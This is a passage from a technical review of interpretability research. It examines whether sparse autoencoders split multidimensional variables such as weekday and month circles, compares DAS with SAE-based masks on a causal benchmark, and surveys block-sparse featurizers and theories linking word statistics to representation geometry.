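| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 66 (71) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 63 (70) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
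| Mask on SAE latents | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 48 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Every method is at chance on the carry in Gemma, and the evidence in Llama is weak. Some swaps in Llama looked successful, but they probably moved the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in those pairs. The swaps failed with random pairs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable at all. That would fit the evidence that Llama adds with Fourier features, a method without an explicit carry.

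Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that DAS does best, since it is the only method that learns its directions from labels. They do not attribute the gap between DAS and SAE latents to splitting.

### What a missing latent does

The weekday circle shows how splitting could lower the scores. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of the seven days, and a swap should turn Monday into Thursday. If the mask omits Monday's latent, Monday's vector remains and the swap misses Thursday, just as steering with Thursday's direction alone does. If the mask omits Thursday's latent, the swap removes Monday's vector without adding Thursday's.

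A swap therefore works only if the mask includes the latents for both days. With $m$ latents missing, the share of swaps between different days that work is

$$\frac{(7-m)(6-m)}{42},$$

which is 71% with one latent missing, 48% with two and 29% with three.

Dilution is more forgiving. If many overlapping latents share the weekdays and the mask misses a random fraction $f$ of them, the swap gives roughly

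$$x' \approx f\,x_{\text{base}} + (1-f)\,x_{\text{other}}.$$

For every pair of days, this stays closest to the right day while $f$ is below about 31%. Diluted variables may be harder to interpret than shattered ones, but a mask can miss a few of their latents with little harm.

Splitting also makes a mask more likely to miss some of a variable's latents. A training pair carries information only about latents that are active on at least one of its two prompts, while DAS adjusts the same few directions on every pair. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed when $N$ latents cover a variable and only one is active at a time. Seeing each latent at least once with 95% probability takes at least $(N-1)\ln(19N)$ examples, which is 30 for seven latents and about 750 for a hundred.

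Their bound is on the data needed to train an SAE, but the same counting argument applies to training a mask. The colour questions provide about 300 training examples, which is plenty if each of the four positions has one latent, but too few if the SAE has split answer order across a hundred latents.

However, a variable can be split across several latents without having an irreducible encoding. If a model gives each of seven dog breeds its own direction, an SAE will have seven latents for them, and a mask has to include them all. So even if missing latents explained the gap, that would not show that the benchmark's variables are multidimensional in the sense of Engels and colleagues.

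### Labels, neurons and lost information

DAS also beats the mask on neurons, which involves no SAE. For answer order on the colour questions in Gemma, DAS has a mean of 77, compared with 63 for neurons and 51 for SAE latents, so more than half of its lead over the latents has nothing to do with SAEs. For the continent, DAS leads the latents by 11 points and the neurons by 9. Its lead over the neurons could be because it uses labels to learn directions.

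The neurons' scores are also evidence against the idea that masks on SAE latents do worse because they have to gather many pieces. A typical direction in Gemma involves most of the residual stream's 2,304 entries, so a mask on neurons probably has to gather hundreds of pieces for any variable. It still does better than a mask on SAE latents for answer order. One difference is that every neuron takes part in every training pair, while most latents are inactive on most pairs.

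Principal components are not sparse either, yet on the colour questions they score almost as low on average as the SAE latents. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples are too few to find good components. The ARC results support this. ARC has over 2,000 training questions, and the components there match the neurons in Gemma and come within two points of DAS in Llama.

The SAE latents did not catch up in the same way. On ARC in Llama, they score 17 points below the principal components, although neither method learns its directions from labels and both use the same kind of mask. This gap is the benchmark's best evidence that something about the SAEs themselves causes the lower score.

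Splitting could explain the advantage of learned subspaces, but so could information lost by the SAE. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the benchmark's swaps leave whatever it fails to reconstruct as it was in the base prompt. If an SAE rebuilt the weekday circle at only 80% of its true radius, swapping every latent would still leave a fifth of the Monday vector in place, giving the same mixture as before with $f = 0.2$. Principal components avoid this problem because together they preserve the whole activation.

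On the colour questions, replacing the whole activation at Gemma's best layer gives an IIA of 77%, while the best SAE mask reaches 65%. Training doesn't penalize the mask for selecting more latents, so it could have selected all of them. If the SAE lost no information, selecting all of them would be equivalent to replacing the whole activation. Either training failed to find a good mask, or the SAE loses information the model needs. Swapping all the latents would distinguish between these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

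The variables are also poorly suited to testing whether dimension matters. None of them is cyclic. Answer order has four values, which need at most three dimensions. The carry has two values, so a single direction would be enough to represent it, yet DAS outscores the SAE latents on it by 16 points in Llama.

The benchmark also tests the letter of the right answer, which has far more possible values than its position. If the gap grew with dimension, it should be larger for the letter. On the colour questions, the gap for the letter is slightly smaller, at 22 points in Gemma and 14 in Llama, compared with 26 and 19 for position. This is only weak evidence against the gap growing with dimension, because SAEs may have unusually clean latents for letters.

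The DAS scores also don't show that each variable sits in one compact subspace. DAS used 16 dimensions for answer order but an eighth of the residual stream for the continent, which is 288 dimensions in Gemma. A middling IIA may also mean that the causal model is right for only some inputs, as Li and colleagues found in their logic task, and that would limit every method's score.

### How much does training matter?

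A 2025 competition based on the benchmark showed that plain DAS can be improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squashes large values, and the other adds a small MLP before the tanh.

| Variable (Llama) | SAE latents | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
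|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 50 (57) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |

The improvements over DAS are about as large as DAS's lead over SAE latents. Changing how a subspace is learned can therefore shift the scores by about as much as the gap that splitting is supposed to explain. The gains were smaller elsewhere. The MLP version raised Llama's mean for answer order on the colour questions from 77 to 81, and the tanh version did not help with the carry.

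Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues saw signs of this in a small network trained on an equality task, where IIA fell in later layers with linear maps but not with non-linear ones. The risk may be lower here, because the team used the MLP only during training and the much simpler tanh version did just as well on RAVEL. But nobody has checked these gains on untrained networks.

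### Comparisons from 2026

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides activation space into regions without using labels. Each region has a centre and ten directions that describe how activations vary around it. A mask then selects centres and directions, as it selects SAE latents. The scores are for the best layer, and those for answer order come from the colour questions.

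| Variable | SAE latents | Regions with local directions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (Gemma) | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent (Llama) | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Answer order (Gemma) | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Answer order (Llama) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

For the continent variable, unsupervised local directions do as well as DAS, so learning directions from labels doesn't fully explain DAS's lead there. For answer order, they do worse than DAS, especially in Llama, where their performance is much closer to that of the SAE latents.

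Shafran and colleagues also restricted the mask in Gemma to the centres of the regions. The score stayed at 86% for the continent but fell from 80% to 39% for answer order. Each centre stands for one patch of activation space, so a set of centres is about as tiled as a description can be. If it can match DAS on the continent, tiling alone can't explain why SAE latents do worse on that variable. Splitting remains a plausible explanation for answer order, which seems to need directions that vary within a region.

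But the comparison is seriously confounded, because Shafran and colleagues trained their regions on the benchmark's own training prompts and used public SAEs trained on general text. Regions learned from prompts about cities may sort cities by continent simply because little else varies in those prompts.

Neither study includes a variable known to lie on a circle, but Dalili and Mahdavi include weekdays and months among ten families of concepts in GPT-2. They trained a block-sparse featurizer, which switches whole groups of six directions on or off, and compared one group with up to six latents from an ordinary SAE. For each family, they selected the group or latents that best detected the family as a whole, then trained a linear classifier to tell the family's members apart. The group averaged 86.2% accuracy, and the best ordinary SAE averaged 68.9%.

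We would expect this result from splitting. If each latent covered one month, six latents could identify only six months and the other six would be indistinguishable, so accuracy could be at most 7/12, or 58%. But the selection rule also puts the SAEs at a disadvantage, because a latent that is active on every month detects months well but may reveal little about which month it is.

The classifier also tests only whether information can be read from the code, not whether the model uses it. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed a group's subspace in Mistral 7B, the total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9% in prompts that call for a month. This shows that the group affects whether the model names a month, but it doesn't show whether the group affects which month the model names. They did not run the same test with SAE latents.

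### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would give both methods the same supervision and use a variable whose ambient dimension is known. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient model because Feucht and colleagues have already found DAS subspaces with high IIA for weekdays, months and hours in it, and Llama Scope has public SAEs for it. No published study seems to have trained a mask on SAE latents for these variables.

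The experiment would use the same pairs of prompts, layer, token and loss for DAS and the mask. It would limit the mask to $n$ latents and raise $n$ step by step. If splitting is the problem, the mask's IIA should keep rising well after $n$ passes the variable's ambient dimension and eventually come close to that of DAS. The restricted $R^2$ of Bhalla and colleagues has a similar design, but it measures reconstruction instead of the model's answers.

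A test has to vary the dimension of the variable while keeping the number of values fixed, since any variable with seven values may need seven latents. It could compare the seven weekdays, which lie on a circle, with seven sizes along a line and seven dog breeds that each have their own direction. If the gap between DAS and sparse latents is equally large for all three, the circle contributes little to it. If the mask on neurons falls as far behind DAS as the sparse latents do, the likely cause is that DAS learns its directions from labels.

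A separate control is needed to test whether the mask on latents does worse because the SAE's reconstruction loses information. One could run DAS on the reconstruction and leave the reconstruction error as it was in the base prompt. This version uses the same labels as ordinary DAS and loses the same information as the mask, but it isn't restricted to the latents' directions. If it does no better than the mask with all latents available, the bottleneck is the SAE's reconstruction rather than splitting.

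One could also vary the splitting directly by training several SAEs on the same activations with different sparsity. On synthetic data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many latents of a TopK SAE made up 90% of the contributions to a feature's subspace. When they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the count for a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while the count for a four-dimensional feature stayed near eight. Reconstruction also got worse, so a comparison across SAEs would still need DAS on each SAE's reconstruction as a control.

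## Can the pieces be regrouped, or the splitting avoided?

Splitting matters less if a researcher can tell which latents belong to the same variable. For weekdays this is easy, because latents for Monday and Tuesday have obvious names. But nobody has a list of all the variables in a language model, so in general researchers have to group latents using the SAE itself, by either the latents' directions or the tokens on which they are active. The alternative is to train a dictionary whose units can each have several dimensions.

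### Clustering decoder directions

Engels and colleagues found their circles of weekdays and months by clustering. They reasoned that an SAE that covers a plane with many latents must give some of them similar directions. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions, and link the pairs above a threshold.
2. Treat every connected set of latents as a cluster. (They also used spectral clustering, another way of dividing up the same graph of similarities.)
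3. Run the SAE on many activations with all latents outside the cluster switched off, and ignore tokens on which nothing in the cluster is active.
4. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions, then look for circles by eye or compute the separability and mixture indices.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day of the week, with the seven directions evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. If clustering links latents whose cosine is above 0.5, each day is linked to its two neighbours, and these links join all seven into one cluster. With a threshold of 0.7, the seven latents stay separate. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down would not join at any positive threshold, because their cosines are 0 or −1. Clustering therefore works best on variables that the SAE has split into many closely spaced latents.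 It would also miss the opposite pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found.

Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The clusters for weekdays, months and years, which they had already found by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The indices can greatly narrow a search, but a person still has to recognise what a cluster represents.

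They also tested whether the recovered weekday plane works for interventions. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they took the plane of the second and third principal components of the weekday cluster, fitted a circular probe inside it, and used the probe to change the starting day. They then subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. The average was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the probe fitted in the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, but the one fitted directly to the activations gave 0.03 and so no longer worked.

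This is good evidence that the SAE had split the weekday plane without losing it. It is weaker evidence of unsupervised discovery, because someone chose the cluster and the two components, and the probe used weekday labels. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may be finding "truer" features than the ordinary probe. A simpler explanation for the better transfer is that the SAE learned from general text, while the ordinary probe was fitted to activations from only 49 prompts and may have picked up details specific to layer 8.

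Regrouping is harder when the SAE has diluted a variable. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents from the same Mistral SAE that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the group's total activation. Some of the rest may represent things other than the month, but a researcher who regrouped only the obvious latents could miss much of the variable.

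### Which latents fire together?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents belong together because of when they are active, not because of where they point. Their method borrows the Ising model from physics, where it describes magnets made of atoms that point either up or down. They ignore the sizes of the latent values and set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't. They then fit

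$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ absorbs how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to agree beyond that, with all other latents held fixed. If there are only two latents, the coupling is

$$J_{12} = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{p(\text{both})\;p(\text{neither})}{p(\text{only 1})\;p(\text{only 2})}.$$

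Suppose two latents are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are active together on 1% of tokens, the rate expected by chance, their coupling is zero. If they are active together on 5%, it is 0.71, and if they are active together on 0.1%, it is −0.63.

Positive couplings throughout a group suggest capture, since the same latents are active for every value of the variable. Strongly negative couplings suggest shattering, because, for example, the Monday latent is off when the Tuesday latent is on. Dilution produces both kinds of coupling. The method therefore groups latents by the strength of their couplings and ignores the sign.

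Holding the other latents fixed removes indirect links. If latent A often fires with B, and B with C, then A and C are correlated, but their coupling can still be zero. On the benchmark of 48 known manifolds, grouping the latents by their couplings produced groups that matched the true manifolds and reconstructed their shapes.

Language is harder, partly because negative couplings are difficult to estimate for rare latents. Two latents that are each active on one token in 10,000 would fire together by chance only about five times in 500 million tokens, so it takes a lot of text to show that they exclude each other. Latents for unrelated topics may also exclude each other only because the topics never share a passage.

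Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the Ising couplings and four other measures could separate three sets of latents on Llama 3.1 8B, with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The other measures were the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, the probability that one latent is active given that the other is, the correlation between their values, and pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the sets most cleanly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed.

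The test involved only nine latents, and only nine of their 36 pairs were made up of latents from the same variable. The test also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the conditional probability, which is much easier to compute.

The choice of latents could explain much of why cosine similarity failed here but worked for Engels and colleagues. Clustering links Monday to Thursday through the days in between. If a test included only the latents for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, their cosines would be −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90, and no sensible threshold would join them. Bhalla and colleagues may even have favoured such sets. Their restricted $R^2$ test gives higher scores to latents at wide angles to one another, and if they chose the nine latents in the same way, cosine similarity was unlikely to group them.

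The two results are also compatible because finding a few circles by clustering shows that the method can work, but not how many other variables it misses.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method, without labels, to a whole BatchTopK SAE. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They report no intervention on this manifold, so we don't know whether the model uses it.

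They call regrouping "possible but unreliable" and regard it as a workaround. The main obstacle is that some latents respond to more than one variable. A latent that responded to both temperatures and colours, for example, would link two groups that should be separate.

The latent values may not be the best way to read a group once it is known. For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared plots of the latent values, the partial reconstructions, and the original activations projected onto the subspace spanned by the group's directions. The projection showed the geometry most faithfully. Regrouping is therefore most useful here for finding a subspace, after which one can ignore how the SAE divided it.

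### Counting groups instead of latents

A block-sparse featurizer avoids the need for regrouping by fixing the groups before training. It divides the code $z$ into groups $z_1, \dots, z_G$ of $b$ coordinates each, and every group has its own $b$ decoder directions $D_g$. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the ideal code as the one that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zD\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_{2,0}, \qquad \|z\|_{2,0} = \text{number of groups with } \|z_g\|_2 > 0.$$

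The paper derives the formula from a simple model of how activations arise. Each group is active with some small probability, and an active group's coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball. The activation is the sum of the active groups' contributions plus Gaussian noise. Under this model, the most probable code for an activation is the one that minimises the formula. $\lambda$ is larger if groups are rarely active. The position inside the ball doesn't affect the penalty because all positions are equally likely.

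As in DAS, rotating the axes within a group has no effect. The rotation leaves the length $\|z_g\|_2$ unchanged, and if the decoder directions rotate to match, the group's contribution $z_g D_g$ also stays the same.

If one group of two directions represents the weekday circle, every day has a penalty of $\lambda$. Splitting the circle more finely would not lower this penalty, so the incentive to split disappears. But seven groups with one day each would also have a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, so the penalty doesn't discourage splitting either. The remaining pressure against splitting comes from the limited number of groups.

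Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that discourages splitting. For each group, they take the map from an activation to the group's contribution and add up its singular values, which measure how much the map stretches each direction. A group that exactly rebuilds the plane of the weekdays has a penalty of 2, while seven groups that each rebuild one day have a total penalty of 7. They prove that if a single feature fills a sphere evenly and the penalty is small enough, every optimal solution uses one group for the whole feature. The proof doesn't cover several features that are active together, which is the normal case in a language model.

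Since finding the exact minimum of the formula is intractable in general, Fel and colleagues built three featurizers that approximate it:

- The vanilla version multiplies the activation by an encoder matrix and keeps the $k$ groups with the greatest length $\|z_g\|_2$.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest groups, but it uses the decoder's own directions as the encoder and keeps the directions within each group perpendicular.
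- The Group Lasso version shortens every group by a fixed amount $\theta$ and switches off those shorter than $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the coordinates $(3, 4)$ become $(2.4, 3.2)$, so the length falls from 5 to 4 but the direction stays the same. Its training loss also penalizes the sum of the groups' lengths.

None of them uses a ReLU, so coordinates can be negative.

### Known manifolds and curves

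Fel and colleagues tested the three featurizers on sums of known manifolds, including circles, spheres and tori, mixed with some single directions. They matched each manifold to the group whose activity best predicted its presence and measured how much of the manifold's variance that group reconstructed. The three featurizers had average $R^2$ values between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while a TopK SAE averaged about 0.53.

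The result confirms that training can find the right groups, but the gap in scores exaggerates how much better the featurizers describe the data. If the score counts only one SAE latent per manifold, as it appears to, the SAE must score low, because a single direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly filled circle and a third of the variance of a sphere. The synthetic data also follows the model that the featurizers are based on.

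Methods rank differently in causal tests than in this one. The mixture of factor analyzers used by Shafran and colleagues scored only 0.38 here because it models each activation with a single region, so it can't represent a sum of several manifolds. But it controlled the continent and answer-order variables in language models better than SAE latents did, partly because it was trained on the benchmark's own prompts.

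Most of the evidence from real networks comes from vision. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and SAEs trained on it divide the orientations among latents in a similar way. Fel and colleagues found one group of 16 directions that is active for curves of every orientation. As the curve turns, the group's contribution traces a closed loop, which was hard to see in the separate latents. They split this loop into waves with different periods. The wave that repeats once per full turn accounts for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats every 180 degrees for 18%, and the one that repeats every 120 degrees for 12%. The 180-degree wave explains an earlier observation that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

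### Other units

Bilinear autoencoders, the subject of *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), change what a single latent computes. An SAE latent depends on one dot product, whereas a bilinear latent can add up the squares of several:

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2.$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ span the plane of the months and both weights are 1, then $z$ is the squared radius of the circle. This value is the same for every month, so one latent can detect all twelve, and the two dot products identify the month. Squaring also discards the sign, so one latent can cover both ends of a line.

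In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear autoencoders on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In every layer they tested, latents that combined several directions gave better reconstructions than latents with only one. But combining directions did not make the latents more stable. When the autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual latents matched by just 15% to 50%, although the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% if the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

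*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) uses a similar name for a method that addresses a different problem. Ordinary SAEs often learn one latent for a concept in pictures and another for the same concept in text. To encourage shared latents, the method groups pairs of inputs, such as a picture and its caption, rather than groups of latents. For the pair's codes $z$ and $w$, the penalty is $\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$. If the picture and the caption activate different latents at a value of 1, the penalty is 2, but if they activate the same latent at that value, it is about 1.41. Each latent is still a single direction, so the incentive to split a circle remains.

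### How large should a group be?

Reconstruction improves whenever groups get larger, so it can't be used to choose their size. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe an activation. Groups save bits because one label identifies several coordinates. For example, specifying which 20 of 4,096 groups are active takes about 179 bits, while specifying which 120 of 24,576 separate latents are active takes about 1,089. But larger groups need more bits for their coordinates. For DINOv3, a large vision model, the shortest total description used groups of two to four dimensions.

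A single size is unlikely to suit every variable. Dalili and Mahdavi trained both kinds of dictionary on synthetic activations that each combined four features of various dimensions. The table shows the share of each feature's variance that each dictionary reconstructed with 32 active coordinates.

| Dimension of the feature | TopK SAE, 32 latents | Four groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
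| 4 | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

The groups were much better for 16-dimensional features, but worse for features with one or 12 dimensions. A 12-dimensional feature needs two groups of eight, which probably leaves too few groups for the other features in the same activation. A one-dimensional feature takes up a whole group even though it needs only one coordinate.

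In GPT-2, the best width also depended on the task. With 30 active coordinates, cutting the width from six to two made representations of a word's first letter more consistent, but made representations of families such as weekdays and countries less consistent.

A group can also be too broad to be a single variable. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 keeps related values together, but it responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

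### Tests on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi made the most thorough comparison on a language model so far, using layer 7 of GPT-2. All the dictionaries had 24,576 directions and about 120 active coordinates per token, and were trained on the same data.

| Measure | Three types of SAE | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved next-token predictions | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 21.7–37.5% | 11.3% |
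| Absorption, concept families | 46.4–55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of predictions from automatic labels | 86.3–88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption means that the main latents for a feature are weak or inactive and others activate in their place. The groups reduced absorption but preserved predictions less well, scoring 98.7% rather than 99.7%, which means that the reconstruction does roughly three to four times as much damage. The groups were also slightly harder to describe in words, probably because each one covers more.

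The result for concept families partly reflects group size, since the comparison scores a group of six directions against individual latents. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores single coordinates in both cases, but the groups' advantage on that test depends on the settings. With 60 active coordinates, one type of SAE had slightly less absorption than the groups.

In the test of telling a family's members apart, the groups led the best SAE by 17 points with six coordinates. With 24 coordinates, the groups scored 94.8% and the SAE 86.7%, so the lead fell to 8 points. The drop suggests how much of the groups' advantage comes from having the information in fewer coordinates. Much of what the SAE missed with six coordinates was available in it, but spread over more latents.

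### Do groups give better control?

Dalili and Mahdavi also used groups to steer Mistral 7B. Adding a vector from the month group raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, and the weekday group had a similar effect on weekday names. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed either probability. Like removing the month group, this test involves no SAE latents and doesn't show whether a group can be used to turn March into October.

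The best direct comparison comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which uses MolmoAct2, a robotics model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The instruction names one of two objects on a table, and the aim is to make the robot reach for the other by editing as few units as possible. An automated search chose the units on one set of scenes, and the test used new scenes. Recovery is the fraction of the activation patch's effect that editing only the chosen units reproduces.

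| Where the edit takes place | Groups of three | Recovery | SAE latents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token before the action | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The group edits needed fewer groups than the SAE edits needed latents at two of the three sites, but they did not work consistently better, and the SAE edits worked clearly better on the image tokens. Because each group contains three coordinates, the group edits changed more coordinates at every site, for example about 61 instead of 36 on the image tokens. A variant trained to preserve the robot's actions did better than the ordinary groups on the image tokens, with a recovery of 88.3%, but worse at the other two sites.

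This is a fairly strong test, because the SAEs used the same data and training procedure and differed only in the size of their units. They also allowed negative values, so they avoided one cause of splitting. But choosing between two objects may not require a multidimensional variable, so the test is weak evidence about months or character counts.

Nobody seems to have used interchange interventions to run the same comparison on a text-only language model with a variable such as the month. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language, where much of an activation changes slowly from token to token and features may form hierarchies. A group can represent a whole circle, but it still describes each token separately.

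## How common are such encodings, and which variables have them

Nobody has a complete list of the variables that a language model tracks, so researchers can't count how many are multidimensional. But one theory predicts which variables should have such encodings, using only how often words occur near each other in text.

### The month circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, develop the theory for word embeddings, simple models that give every word one fixed vector. What such a model learns depends on a table with one entry for each pair of words, roughly

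$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors match their entry as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

In the part of the table that covers the twelve months, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. If $c(d)$ is the entry for an interval of $d$ months, each row of this 12-by-12 matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves around the year. Multiplying the matrix by a wave that rises and falls $k$ times a year gives the same wave back, scaled by a number $\lambda_k$:

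$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}.$$

The sum covers all twelve intervals. The sine terms cancel because an interval counts the same forwards and backwards. A sine wave has the same $\lambda_k$ as the cosine wave, so for each $k$ from 1 to 5, month $m$ gets the two coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\right).$$

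For $k = 1$, these coordinates put the months in calendar order around a circle, 30 degrees apart.

Suppose $c(d)$ starts at 1 and halves with every month of distance, down to 1/64 at six months. Then $\lambda_1$ is 1.98, $\lambda_2$ is 0.98, and the values keep falling to 0.33 for $\lambda_6$. If we leave out the part that all the months share, the first circle holds 44% of the variance, and a second circle, which the months go around twice a year, holds 22%. A plot of the first two principal components would show a clean circle, even though more than half the variance lies in the other nine dimensions. This could partly explain why the month loops in real models bend out of the plane.

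The result depends on $c(d)$ falling smoothly with distance. If every pair of dog breeds occurred together equally often, all the waves would have the same $\lambda$ and no plane would stand out. Seven breeds would then be equally far apart in six dimensions, which would make them a mixture and not an irreducible encoding.

Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The predicted shapes matched well in both. They had to exclude "May" when computing the principal components of the word embeddings, because the word's other meaning shifts its vector. Gemma uses context to distinguish the two meanings. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes, partly because its simplest form assumes the full table has no negative eigenvalues, whereas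 the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

### Years and places

The years from 1700 to 2020 don't wrap around, so their part of the table isn't circulant. If the entries fall exponentially with distance, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the range. A wave with frequency $k_n$ gets an amplitude of

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}},$$

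where $\sigma$ sets how far the association between years reaches. Slow waves therefore dominate. The first two draw an open loop, and the faster ones add ripples like those in the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nothing about years is cyclic, yet the theory still gives them a curve in several dimensions.

The embeddings of real years follow these curves, with kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that those years are not interchangeable with others.

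The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a year from such a curve. A sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp, and the squared error of the best probe falls roughly as $1/r$ when it can use the first $r$ components. We should therefore expect linear probes for years or places to work well when the encoding is curved.

Places show a similar pattern in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map, both in the word embeddings and in Gemma. The exception is Gemma's first component, which reflects whether a state's name takes two tokens, as "New York" does.

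### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues simulated text that never mentions two months together by setting all the entries for pairs of months to zero, the value expected by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

The information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". Suppose that each word $i$ is most common at some time of year $t_i$, and that its frequency at time $t$ is

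$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ peaks at zero. Averaging over the year then makes the association between any two seasonal words depend only on how far apart their seasons are. With $N$ such words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, while erasing the 144 entries between months can change them only by a fixed amount. In a small test, ten highly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

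This makes the prediction much broader, because it covers any variable that many words' frequencies depend on smoothly, even one without a set of names that often occur together. Season, historical period and location clearly qualify, and temperature and age probably do too. But the theory predicts little about variables that no word refers to, such as the number of characters in the current line or the position of the right answer. It also predicts the shape of an encoding but not whether a model uses it. GPT-2, for example, has the month circle but can't do month arithmetic.

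### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to any symmetry described by a mathematical group. They first repeated the month case on a smaller Wikipedia sample. Replacing the entry for each pair of months with the average over all pairs the same interval apart reproduced the table with an $R^2$ of 0.87, so the symmetry holds well but not perfectly.

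Their best new example is music. In 371 Bach chorales, the table of which chords occur near each other barely changes if one transposes all 24 major and minor chords by the same interval, or mirrors them, which swaps major and minor. A table that is exactly unchanged by both operations has only 19 free numbers and still explains 82% of the variation. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles in the same planes, one for the major chords and one for the minor chords. The learned embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord. The match was also close in ChordBERT, a language model for chord sequences, but that test is weaker because the prediction used similarities between the model's own activations.

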